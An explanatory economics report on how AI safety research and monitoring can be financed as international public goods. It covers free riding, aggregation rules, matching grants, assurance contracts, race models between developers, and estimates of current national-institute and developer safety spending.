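# How to Finance International Public Goods Such as AI Safety Research and Monitoring

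## What makes AI safety research or monitoring an international public good?

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically keep from people who did not pay. If its benefits cross borders, it is an international public good, and if they reach nearly every country, it is a global one. Disease eradication and a stable climate are standard examples. There is no world government to tax people for these goods, so they depend on agreements between states and voluntary contributions from companies, foundations and individuals.

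AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and limiting the harm from them. Monitoring is continuing observation of AI systems, the incidents in which they go wrong, and whether companies and states comply with the rules, including by inspection. In 2024 several international groups described this work as a public good. At a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that September, leading Chinese and Western scientists concluded that the risks made it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good" (statement reproduced in Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). In May 2026 Singapore convened a scientific exchange whose stated purpose was to drive public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with the technology, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore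 Consensus 2026* (2026).

Whether AI safety work is an international public good affects how to finance it, because people rarely pay enough for what they can get for free. Some kinds of AI safety work fit the definition much better than others.

### Rivalry, exclusion and free riding

A street lamp is a small-scale public good. It lights the pavement as well for ten pedestrians as for one, which economists call non-rivalry, and the householder who pays for it cannot practically keep the light from the neighbours, which they call non-excludability. Bread has neither property. Knowledge is the clearest case of non-rivalry. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, by Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, gives the example of the Pythagorean theorem, which people have used since antiquity without using it up. Sharing it with one more person takes only the effort of telling them.

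A good can have one of these properties without the other. A satellite network can serve an extra subscriber at almost no cost, but its owner can cut off anyone who doesn't pay. Economists call this a club good, and subscriptions can finance it. Fish in the open ocean are the reverse case, since nobody can keep others from catching them, but every catch leaves fewer.

Whether a good is excludable is often a choice. Kaul and colleagues distinguish a good's potential to be public from whether it is public in practice. They point out that patents routinely make knowledge exclusive, sometimes for good reason, since inventors need a reward. An AI company that finds a better way to stop its models from lying can exclude others from the method by keeping it secret, but it permanently loses that ability once it publishes.

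Externalities are costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it and are not reflected in its price. Someone who gets a flu jab also protects colleagues who paid nothing for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a harmful example, an AI system that enables people to make non-consensual intimate images. The victims bear costs that never appear in the developer's accounts, so the developer has less reason to prevent the harm than society does.

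Free riding means enjoying a benefit and leaving others to pay for it. If one resident of a block of flats always replaces the stairwell bulb, the rest will leave the job to that resident. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes a similar problem among AI developers. Many people gain when the field prepares well for accidents, while the costs fall on the companies that slow development, narrow a product's release or pay for standby capacity. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), underinvestment persists even when every party recognises the collective benefit.

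### Joint products and reach

Some public goods get made anyway because their producers also benefit privately. A country that vaccinates its children mainly protects itself, but it also protects its neighbours. Economists call this a joint product. A good AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers people like. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives RLHF as an example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it also improves the model's performance. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to develop it. Inspecting someone else's data centre does not bring the inspector a similar benefit.

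The reach of an output is the set of countries, firms and people that benefit from it. A test of whether a chatbot respects one country's election law has national reach. A laboratory that checks models for European Union regulators has regional reach, and a members-only warning service reaches only its members. A technique that stops models from helping to build a pathogen protects people even in countries with no AI industry, so its reach is close to global.

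Definitions differ on how widely a good's benefits must spread for it to count as a global public good. Kaul and colleagues give a strict definition, under which the good benefits all countries, people and generations, and a looser one, under which it benefits more than one group of countries and discriminates against no population group or generation. William Nordhaus, whose definition appears in KEI's *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods*, requires impacts "indivisibly spread around the entire globe". Most AI safety work would fail the stricter tests, so "international" is usually a safer word than "global".

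### How separate efforts add up

Whether one country can supply a public good alone depends on the aggregation technology, the rule for combining countries' contributions into a total. Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort.

- Under summation every unit counts equally and the total is 16. Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions work this way. So, roughly, do reports of AI incidents, since each one adds to the shared record whichever country sends it.
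- Under the weakest-link rule the smallest effort decides and the total is 2. Polio eradication is the usual case, because one country with poor vaccination can reinfect the rest. Protecting powerful AI models against theft is similar: if three companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to break into only the worst-guarded one.
- Under the best-shot rule the largest effort decides and the total is 9. One laboratory that discovers a vaccine has discovered it for everyone. A published safety technique works the same way, and the less successful attempts add little.

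The rule determines which country's extra money helps. An extra unit from the country already giving 9 increases the amount provided under summation and best shot, but not under weakest link. An extra unit from the country giving 2 increases it under summation and weakest link, but not under best shot. *Providing (Contested) Global Public Goods* (Kaul, 2008) concludes that when a weakest-link good falls short because a country lacks resources, richer countries may serve their own interest by paying for it. Better scanners at their own airports do little to protect them if passengers arrive from airports without scanners.

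Real cases rarely depend only on the smallest or largest effort. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) studies "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, in which the smallest or largest effort, respectively, counts most but the others also count. Its examples include atmospheric monitoring and computer viruses. AI safety probably fits these intermediate categories. Good security at the company with the most dangerous model still helps when other companies' security is weaker, and a second research team is useful when nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

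### Six outputs

These distinctions are easier to apply to particular outputs than to "AI safety" at large.

1. A published alignment method. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A research team spends months finding a training technique and publishes it, and any developer can then use it, as with RLHF. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the large spillovers and heavy upfront costs of basic research of this kind, which are the standard reasons for public grants.
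2. An open testing tool. This is free software that puts a fixed set of tasks to a model, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and scores the results. Someone has to keep it up to date, because models outgrow old tests.
3. A test of one company's model. A government institute or a contractor gets access to a model before release, looks for dangerous abilities and reports to the company, and perhaps to the government. The public may never see the report.
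4. An incident-reporting network. Developers and national authorities report serious failures to a common desk, which warns the other members. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a proposal from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, would have companies report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and significant loss of control, all within about 72 hours.
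5. Inspections under an agreement. Countries promise, for instance, to declare their largest training runs, and inspectors check that they do. The Venice scientists listed possible methods: independent audits, audit trails in software, and mechanisms built into AI chips.
6. An international scientific assessment. A panel of experts reviews the research and publishes its findings free of charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the existing example. It came out on 3 February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries, according to Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*.

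| Output | Can anyone shut others out? | Reach | Aggregation technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment method | No, once it is public | Close to global, through the developers that adopt it | Best shot |
| Open testing tool | No, while the code stays open | Global in principle; in practice, wherever people have the skills and model access to use it | Best shot for the design, summation for upkeep |
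| Test of one company's model | Yes; the company and the testers control the report | The company, its customers and bystanders; wider if the testers publish | Best shot for one model, weakest link across all models |
| Incident-reporting network | Yes; alerts can go to members only (a club good) | Members, with some spillover | Summation for the record, weakest link for early warning |
| Inspections under an agreement | From the findings, yes; from the lower risk, no | The parties directly, other countries through the lower risk | Weakest link |
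| International scientific assessment | No | Global | Best shot |

Several of these entries are judgements. One competent test is enough to establish what a given model can do, and a second adds less, but testing a hundred models gives little reassurance if the dangerous one goes untested. Likewise, an incident desk can build a useful statistical picture from whatever reports it gets, but its ability to raise the alarm is limited by the member that detects least or conceals most.

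### Core and complementary activities

An international public good has a part that is produced once, for everyone, and a part that each country has to carry out at home before it can benefit. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Financing and Providing Global Public Goods* (2001), written by Francisco Sagasti under Keith Bezanson's direction, calls these the core component and the complementary activities. In its example of HIV drugs, the core could be just producing the drugs and guaranteeing their availability at a reasonable price, with clinics and treatment left to each country, or it could extend to treating patients.

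That boundary greatly affects how much spending is counted. The same study cites World Bank estimates that in the mid-1990s about $5 billion a year of development aid went directly to global public goods and another $11 billion went to the complementary activities needed to produce and use them. Including the complementary activities more than triples the total.

For an open testing tool, the core is writing and maintaining the software. The complementary part is staff who can run it, computing power, tests in local languages, and a regulator with the authority to act on a bad result. A tool that only four countries can operate is a global public good in name only. For weakest-link goods, the distinction between core and complementary parts almost disappears, because the good consists of what each country does at home. Countries can't download protection against theft from a central source,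 for example. Whether international or national budgets should cover each of these costs is a separate question of fairness and capacity.

### The Oxford Martin and Carnegie analysis

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Its 16 authors work at institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Concordia AI in Beijing, and Tsinghua University. They recommend no specific policy and note that not all of them agree with every point.

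Blomquist and colleagues start by observing that people who call AI safety a public good mean different things. The Venice scientists meant safety protocols and verification. In the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the same month, the term referred to scientific understanding. In a Chinese report from July 2024, it referred to the capacity to govern, and a United Nations advisory body included all of these as well as infrastructure. Blomquist and colleagues sort the candidates into three layers, which are technical (reliable systems and the tools for testing them), knowledge, and institutions. They also separate the good itself, such as freedom from catastrophic failures, from the means of producing it. Researchers, money and computing power are rival and excludable, even when the knowledge they produce is neither.

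They see advantages in viewing safety this way. It gives a reason for public investment and international coordination, and it allows for what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, meaning one or a few states with so much at stake that they would supply the good even if nobody else paid. An AI power could fund safety work to protect itself and, in doing so, benefit everyone. They add that a power acting alone may also intensify the race with its rivals.

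The first of their warnings concerns accountability. A small number of companies and states build the most powerful systems, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for making those systems safe. Treating safety as a good that humanity owes to itself weakens that responsibility. This warning applies more strongly to a test of one company's model, which deals with a risk the company itself created, than to an international scientific assessment, where the label would not excuse any single responsible party. Calling the company's test a global public good could amount to a subsidy. They also see a related danger that companies may do less safety research if they expect to have to share their advances while bearing the costs.

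The paper calls the other main problem the "safety-capability paradox": much safety work requires advanced capabilities or produces them. For example, better interpretability, or understanding of what goes on inside a model, could help overseers but also enable riskier applications. States may then refuse to share safety advances with their competitors, and companies can present ordinary product improvement as safety, which the paper calls "safety-washing". The paper classes monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms as separable from capabilities. It classes alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing systems too complex for people to check unaided as entangled with them. The division is rough, since evaluation frameworks appear in both groups, depending on how much AI reasoning they need.

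The distinction between entangled and separable work still matters for finance. Companies have commercial reasons to do most of the entangled work, because it is a joint product, while the separable work brings in less revenue and reveals less that would help a rival. On that reasoning, the case for international funding is stronger for monitoring and testing than for alignment research, except for alignment methods that no company expects to profit from.

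Equity remains a concern because developing countries may see safety requirements as a brake on their own use of AI, much as they saw emissions limits in climate negotiations.

### Is the label any use?

Critics have long complained that "global public good" can mean almost anything. Devpolicy's *Public enemies* (2017) calls the concept an "abstruse and surprising hit" that economist Inge Kaul and her colleagues brought into development policy around the turn of the century, and that most donor governments then included in their explanations of what aid is for. *Building Financing Models to Support Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026), a policy brief from Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, cites OECD data that count as much as 60% of bilateral aid in 2017–21 as spending on global public goods, and a Norwegian study that puts the share of Norway's own aid at around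 20% in 2015–20. The two figures cover different donors and years, but they also use different definitions, and the OECD figure includes the cost of hosting refugees in the donor country. According to the brief, twenty years of policy discussion got lost in disputes over definition and measurement.

The other complaint is that the term presents political questions as economic ones. The political scientists Pouliot and Thérien argue that an approach inherited from economics misses how global policy is made, and they prefer to study it as "bricolage", or improvisation with whatever is at hand. Blomquist and colleagues report a similar postcolonial criticism, that talk of common goods can impose the same duties on all countries for a problem that a few created. Kaul herself predicts conflict wherever a good affects everyone, or compels everyone to contribute, while only a few gain much from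 it.

The study for the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs had already proposed reducing the vagueness by using the term only for those aspects of a problem that largely meet three conditions: significant cross-border externalities, non-excludability and non-rivalry. Bodansky (2012), in *What's in a Concept?*, describes global public goods as "externalities writ large" that create incentives to free ride. One could also drop the term and lose little, because those incentives would remain.

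This seems enough to answer the criticism that the term is vague, as long as people apply it to outputs rather than aspirations. A finance ministry cannot budget for "AI safety", but it can budget for an open testing tool, which has a cost, a set of users and a predictable temptation to let someone else pay. The critics are largely right about politics, and the Swedish study concedes that no definition of a global public good is free of values, interests and power. Somebody has to decide which dangers the tool tests for, and a government that had no part in that decision can reasonably hesitate to pay.

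Money for any of these outputs can come through five channels:

- Membership dues, or assessed contributions: members of an organisation make compulsory payments under an agreed formula.
- Voluntary contributions: each giver decides how much to pay and when, and may earmark the money for a purpose of its own.
- Pooled funds: several givers put money into one pot and allocate it by common rules, often after periodic rounds of pledges known as replenishments.
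- Taxes and levies: governments make an activity or industry pay a compulsory charge, and a levy's proceeds go to a stated purpose.
- Private money: companies, foundations and individuals pay, out of self-interest, philanthropy or some of both.

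## Why do countries and companies pay too little on their own?

A government deciding how much to spend on an international public good usually compares the cost with the benefit to its own citizens. Because it leaves out benefits to other countries, it stops spending while another dollar would still do more than a dollar's worth of good worldwide. Companies likewise leave out benefits to their competitors and the public. Spending can fall short even when everyone involved acts responsibly and wants the total to be higher.

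### What countries do alone and what would be best for all

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good is enough. Baking another loaf of bread makes sense if a single buyer values it above its cost. A public good is non-rival, so the test is what one more unit is worth to all its users added together. Samuelson's condition is to keep spending until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (MB, the value of one more unit) equals the marginal cost (MC, the cost of that unit):

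MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) shows that each paying country, when acting alone, stops adding funding once its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, regardless of how much another unit would benefit the others.

An invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Five countries, A to E, share an incident-reporting network. Each values total spending G at v × ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm and v is 40 for A, 25 for B, 15 for C and 10 each for D and E. Spending and value are both in millions of dollars a year, so each unit of spending costs 1. An extra unit is worth v/G to a country, so its value falls as total spending rises.

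Country A pays until its own benefit from another dollar, 40/G, falls to $1, at G = 40. At that level another dollar of spending is worth 63 cents to B, 38 cents to C and 25 cents each to D and E, so none of them pays anything. But the five countries together would gain $2.50 from that dollar. Samuelson's condition is 100/G = 1, so the efficient level is 100, two and a half times what they spend.

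### Do large countries carry small ones?

Olson and Zeckhauser give a similar example of two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same enemy. Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would alone. This is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought, so Little Atlantis buys none. If defence spending also makes each country feel poorer and less willing to spend more, the split is less extreme, but the larger country's share of the cost still exceeds its share of the benefit.

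Olson and Zeckhauser used NATO to test whether larger allies spend a larger share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal, one of the exceptions, spent 7.7%, which Zeckhauser later attributed to its colonies. Its army was a joint product, serving both the alliance and Portugal's own purposes in Africa.

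Large countries also have wider military interests, so their higher spending doesn't prove that small allies are free riding. *Free-riding in alliances* (Neumayer and Plumper, 2015) avoids this problem by looking at how each smaller NATO ally's spending responded to growth in American and Soviet spending from 1956 to 1988. It found that the vast majority did free ride, as the theory predicts, but the smallest allies did so no more than the middle-sized ones, which undermines the theory's claim that smaller countries free ride more.

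Some countries do pay for a public good that others use while contributing little. *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) explains that a country may do this because it is richer, cares more about the good, gets private benefits from contributing, or can produce the good more cheaply. These factors can work against each other. In one of the paper's examples, the poorest of three countries values the good most and pays the most, while the richest pays nothing. In 2000, Denmark had only the 13th largest economy of 18 NATO allies, but it gave the largest share of national product to peacekeeping.

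The country or company that has the most at stake in AI safety, or can do the work best, will therefore probably bear most of the burden, even if it isn't the biggest economy. Other countries may rely on a small country with an unusually good testing institute, for example. Buchholz and Sandler call this the "curse of being more productive" because, in their model, the most productive contributors end up worse off than less productive ones with the same income.

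### Why it is hard to agree on shares

The five countries in the example could all gain by agreeing to raise spending from 40 to 100. This would cost another 60 and be worth about 92 to them together, leaving a surplus of about 32. Agreement is difficult because much of the gain goes to the country that is already paying.

The four smaller countries together gain only about 55 from the extra 60 of spending, so they would lose about 5 if they paid for all of it. A must therefore pay at least about 5 on top of its original 40. It could easily afford that, since it gains nearly 37, but it may feel that it should not have to pay more after paying for everything up to now.

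The table shows what happens when each country pays in proportion to how much it values the good, a rule many people would consider fair.

| Country | Value v | Pays when acting alone | Gain from G rising to 100 | Extra payment under proportional shares | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 36.7 | 0 | +36.7 |
| B | 25 | 0 | 22.9 | 25 | −2.1 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 13.7 | 15 | −1.3 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 9.2 | 10 | −0.8 |
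| E | 10 | 0 | 9.2 | 10 | −0.8 |
| All five | 100 | 40 | 91.6 | 60 | +31.6 |

Every country except A would do better by refusing to sign and letting A carry on alone. They would lose little by signing, but a finance ministry that notices the loss will not sign. Any agreement that all five prefer to the present has A paying between 45 and 77, and the economics does not determine where in that range A's payment should fall.

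Countries also know better than anyone else how much they value the public good. If their shares of the cost depend on that value, each has a reason to understate it.

Once countries have accepted fixed shares of the cost, they can all want the same level of spending. If B pays 25% of whatever the network costs, an extra dollar of spending costs it 25 cents. It wants spending to rise until its benefit from another dollar, 25/G, equals 0.25, which gives G = 100. The same calculation gives 100 for the other four. Olson and Zeckhauser call this marginal cost sharing, and NATO used it for common pipelines and supply depots. There the pattern reversed, and smaller members tended to spend a larger share of national income on infrastructure than larger ones. Part of the reason is that the facilities were in continental Europe and brought business to the countries that hosted them, so cost sharing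 explains only part of the reversal.

### Outside money and crowding out

Suppose a foundation sees that the network is underfunded and gives it 10. Country A still wants a total of 40, so it cuts its own payment to 30. The network is no better off, and the foundation has in effect given 10 to A's treasury. Economists call this crowding out. In this example, only the part of a gift above 40 would add to the network's funding, because A would already have cut its payment to zero.

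A more general result is the neutrality theorem, which Peter Warr proved in 1983 and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Under the theorem, moving income between people who all contribute to a public good changes neither the total provided nor anyone's private consumption, as long as nobody stops or starts contributing.

One of Buchholz and Sandler's examples, with its numbers multiplied by 30, shows why. Three countries have incomes of 30, 60 and 90, and each wants to spend as much on itself as all three together spend on the public good. The poorest pays nothing, the middle one pays 10 and the richest pays 40, for a total of 50. Each of the two payers has 50 left for itself. If 6 of income moves from the richest country to the middle one, the richest pays 6 less, the middle one pays 6 more, and the total is still 50.

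Countries and companies pay too little on their own because money that others spend on the good is as useful to a contributor as its own money. Each contributor cares about its own income plus what the others give, and a transfer of income between contributors leaves that sum unchanged. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) notes that, as a result, if a government taxes the contributors and spends the proceeds on the same good, they cut their own payments by exactly the amount of the tax.

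Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review the theorem's limits in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. The theorem fails if a transfer makes somebody stop contributing. In the three-country example, taking 15 from the middle country, which pays only 10, and giving it to the richest raises the total from 50 to 52.5, so greater inequality increases the supply. The theorem also fails if the money comes from outside the group of contributors. An outside gift of 15 raises the total from 50 to 55, so a third of the gift adds to the total. A levy is therefore more likely to add money if it collects from countries or companies that would otherwise pay nothing.

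Neutrality also depends on donors caring only about total funding, but people often enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a "warm glow". For donors who give partly for this reason, a government grant isn't a perfect substitute for their own gift.

Evidence on whether government funding displaces private giving comes mostly from charities, and the results depend heavily on the method. A meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), found that an extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by 64 cents on average in experiments but raised them by 6 cents in non-experimental data. Government support reduced donations in about two-thirds of all the estimates and increased them in the rest.

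Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Experiments typically involve students dividing small sums in a laboratory. In real-world data, a disaster can lead both governments and private donors to give more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as though one increase caused the other. Abigail Payne recognised this problem in an early study and estimated crowding out of about 50%, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*

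Other careful studies find less crowding out. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a study that compared winners and losers among 5,000 British charities that applied for National Lottery grants. The grants did not displace other income, and medium-sized charities even received more of it. Grants may reassure donors that a charity is sound. They may also reduce giving without changing how donors feel, since some studies attribute the whole fall to charities doing less fundraising.

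Funding from one source seems to crowd out funding from others, but usually only in part. It is uncertain how far this applies to governments. A few large funders of AI safety work, who know each other's budgets well, probably adjust to one another more than thousands of small donors do. Funders who want to avoid the problem can ask what a grantee's other supporters would have paid otherwise, or make their own payments depend on what others pay.

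### Matching

The second approach is a matching grant. Suppose a fund adds 1.5 units to the network for every unit A pays. Each unit from A now adds 2.5 units to total spending, so A keeps paying until 2.5 × 40/G = 1, which gives G = 100. A pays 40, as before, and the fund pays 60. If the fund had given the network 60 with no conditions, A would have paid nothing and the total would have been 60.

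Someone has to supply the 60, which raises the burden-sharing problem again. The four smaller countries would lose 5 if they paid it all, so either A has to put about 5 into the fund as well or an outsider has to help. On their own, the four would do best to offer only 0.5 units for every unit from A. That costs them 20, brings total spending to 60 and gives them benefits worth about 24.

The theory is fairly encouraging about modest matches like this one. Faias and colleagues report a result by Liu that small matching grants always make everyone better off if everyone is already contributing, and may do so when some are not. According to IZA World of Labor, warm glow could make a match less effective, but theory alone doesn't settle whether it will. Matching also gives a donor no incentive to pay more once it has reached the fund's limit. If a fund matches only the first 20 of A's payments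 and A would have paid 20 anyway, the match gives A no reason to increase its contribution.

### Assurance contracts

Some countries or companies hold back because they fear paying for something that never gets built. An assurance contract deals with this by making a pledge binding only if enough others pledge too. Crowdfunding works this way when backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

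In the five-country example, a contract could require A to pay 52, B 20, C 12, and D and E 8 each, for a total of 100. It would take effect only if all five signed, so no country could stay out and still benefit from it. Each country would be choosing between a total of 100 and a total of 40, and each would gain by signing.

The threat may not be credible. The other four have already pledged 92. Going ahead without E would cost them 52 more than the present arrangement and bring them benefits worth about 75, so they would almost certainly do so. E can see this and may refuse. Scott Barrett makes this point about treaties in general in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The more countries supply a good, the more they lose by withdrawing it to punish one defector. His example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which other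 countries were willing to implement after the United States declined to join.

A lower threshold is more believable but brings back free riding, because some countries can hope the others will reach it without them. Requiring unanimity therefore suits small groups, such as a handful of leading AI developers, better than the whole UN membership.

The parties also have to agree on the threshold. That is simple for a building with a known price, but it is much harder to agree on how much safety research is enough. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments modeled on climate change in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was needed, their investment collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

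### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

So far each country's spending has simply added to the total. The results change when the smallest or largest effort decides.

Suppose the five countries must each guard dangerous AI models against theft, and G is the protection at the worst-guarded site. Country A would pay for a level of 40, but anything it spends beyond the weakest country's level is wasted. D and E stop at 10, so the group can't get above 10 without help. It may not even reach 10, because if each country expects the others to stop at 4, none has a reason to go higher.

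The efficient level is 20. Raising protection by one unit now costs 5, since all five countries must pay, and the combined benefit of another unit, 100/G, equals 5 when G = 20. Raising protection from 10 to 20 costs each country another 10. D and E gain only about 7 each, so each would lose about 3. A gains almost 28, so it could pay its own share, cover both losses and still be more than 11 better off. It therefore makes sense for A to pay for work in D and E, provided that the money depends on the work being done. An unconditional payment would leave D and E as unwilling as before to spend more on protection.

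With a best-shot good, such as the search for a new safety technique, each party may wait for another to act. Suppose C has set up a research programme of 15. If spending simply added up, A would top this up to 40. Under the best-shot rule, A has to start its own programme from nothing, paying 40 for a gain of about 39, so it spends nothing. The world then gets a programme of 15, although A, the richest beneficiary, would have paid for one of 40 if C had done nothing. The efficient solution is a single programme of 100 that everyone helps pay for.

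Many best-shot goods are also all-or-nothing, in that a vaccine either exists or doesn't. Barrett argues these are easier to supply. If one country's benefit exceeds the whole cost, that country will probably pay alone, as the United States did for polio vaccines. Otherwise several countries have to coordinate, as they did to build the CERN physics laboratory. But with vaccines for tropical diseases, the countries that benefit most often can't afford the cost, and the countries that can afford it benefit little.

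### Competition between AI developers

In the simple model, a country that pays too much for a public good loses only the money, but an AI developer that spends an extra three months on testing may also lose the market. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that private returns favour speed and being first to market, while the returns to society depend on resilience. Countries that regard AI as a source of military or economic power face similar pressure.

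Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains and extends their model. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a rival's win would be for a developer, and is the same for all of them. At 0, a rival's win is as good as the developer's own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

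When every developer knows the others' capabilities, the leader in the model chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.25 lowers that chance to 50%. These numbers are not forecasts, and the model assumes that every developer loses everything in a disaster. But it shows that a developer may take a large risk with its own future to stay ahead, so having a great deal at stake doesn't guarantee that it will pay for safety.

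In the five-country example, when one contributor cuts back, the others contribute more, so the total is fairly stable. In the race, by contrast, when one developer cuts safety, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs, and a small change can spread through the industry.

Bova and colleagues study one remedy, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so it is an assurance contract. If developers promise half of these profits to causes they value as highly as their own victory, enmity in the example above halves to 0.25 and the leader's safety level doubles to 0.4. However, a company that had just won such a race might not keep the promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

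The race most affects safety work that delays a developer's own product, such as testing before release or tighter security. A foundation loses no market share by paying an independent group to maintain an open testing tool, and a country with no leading AI company is not in the race. For them the simple model is a reasonable guide, and the main obstacles are free riding and crowding out.

Armstrong and colleagues found that telling developers more about their position in the race can increase the overall risk of disaster. A monitoring body that publishes which company is ahead, and by how much, could therefore add to the competitive pressure it was set up to monitor. It might do better to report on safety practices and keep the rankings confidential.

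## How much is spent on AI safety and monitoring now, and how much would be enough?

There is no reliable world total for spending on AI safety and monitoring. Governments publish budgets for some of their testing institutes, but AI companies mostly don't disclose their safety spending. The available figures cover different years and activities, so they can't be meaningfully added up, but they do show rough sizes. National institutes together probably spend around $200 million a year, and one leading AI company may spend more than $1 billion a year on computing power for safety work.

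### National institutes

Britain has the largest known budget. In October 2025 its science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to continue its existing work. A year later, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times). That is $161 million at the exchange rate in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). Neither article gives the number of years the new money covers. If it were spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by half.

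The other institutes are much smaller. The American one started in 2024 with $10 million, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024). The personal site veda.ng cites an October 2024 estimate by the think tank CSIS that most institutes had about $10 million a year. The Australian figure below comes from another personal site, hey.paris. The Canadian, Singaporean and Japanese figures come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned web page, and deserve less trust.

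| Country | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m a year, plus £120m | Running the institute; the extra money has no published yearly split |
| US | $10m (2024) | The first funding package, before the government reorganised the institute in June 2025 |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | The institute's whole budget for the period |
| Singapore | S$10m a year | Annual running costs |
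| Australia | A$29.9m | A total commitment, not an annual budget |
| Japan | About 23 staff | People, not money |

The EU never set up an AI safety institute. Its AI Office does the testing and also enforces the EU's AI law, so the Office's budget would cover more than testing.

Eight AI safety institutes cost about $10 million a year each, and adding Britain's brings the total to about $160 million a year. Including a quarter of the new British money raises it to $200 million. This estimate leaves out the EU and relies partly on 2024 figures, so it could easily be wrong by half.

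### Grants, pledges and credits

It is easy to count public research money twice, or to count money that has little to do with safety. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the British institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000 each and is probably already in the institute's budget. The UK-led Alignment Project pools money from several funders, so its money could also be counted twice. The national research funder UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, but this covers the whole field, including energy-efficient AI and new products.

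The figures for the October 2026 Budget are also confusing. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, while The Straits Times reports £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. The larger figure probably includes the smaller one. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also promised £200 million in credits for their own models. Credits are useful to a laboratory, but it can't pay salaries with them, and they cost the companies less than their list price.

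Private pledges also mix purposes. The OpenAI Foundation's, for example, covers health research as well as work on AI risks.

### What developers spend

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power ("compute") Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

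Converting that share into dollars takes some guesswork. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than the $8.95 billion it spent in the whole first half, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The third-quarter total includes the cost of serving customers. If research and development accounted for half to three-quarters of that total, safety compute would cost $300 million to $450 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

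The upper end is plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that at least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. But the estimate is based on a single week, leaves out salaries, and uses the company's own definition of safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its safety spending.

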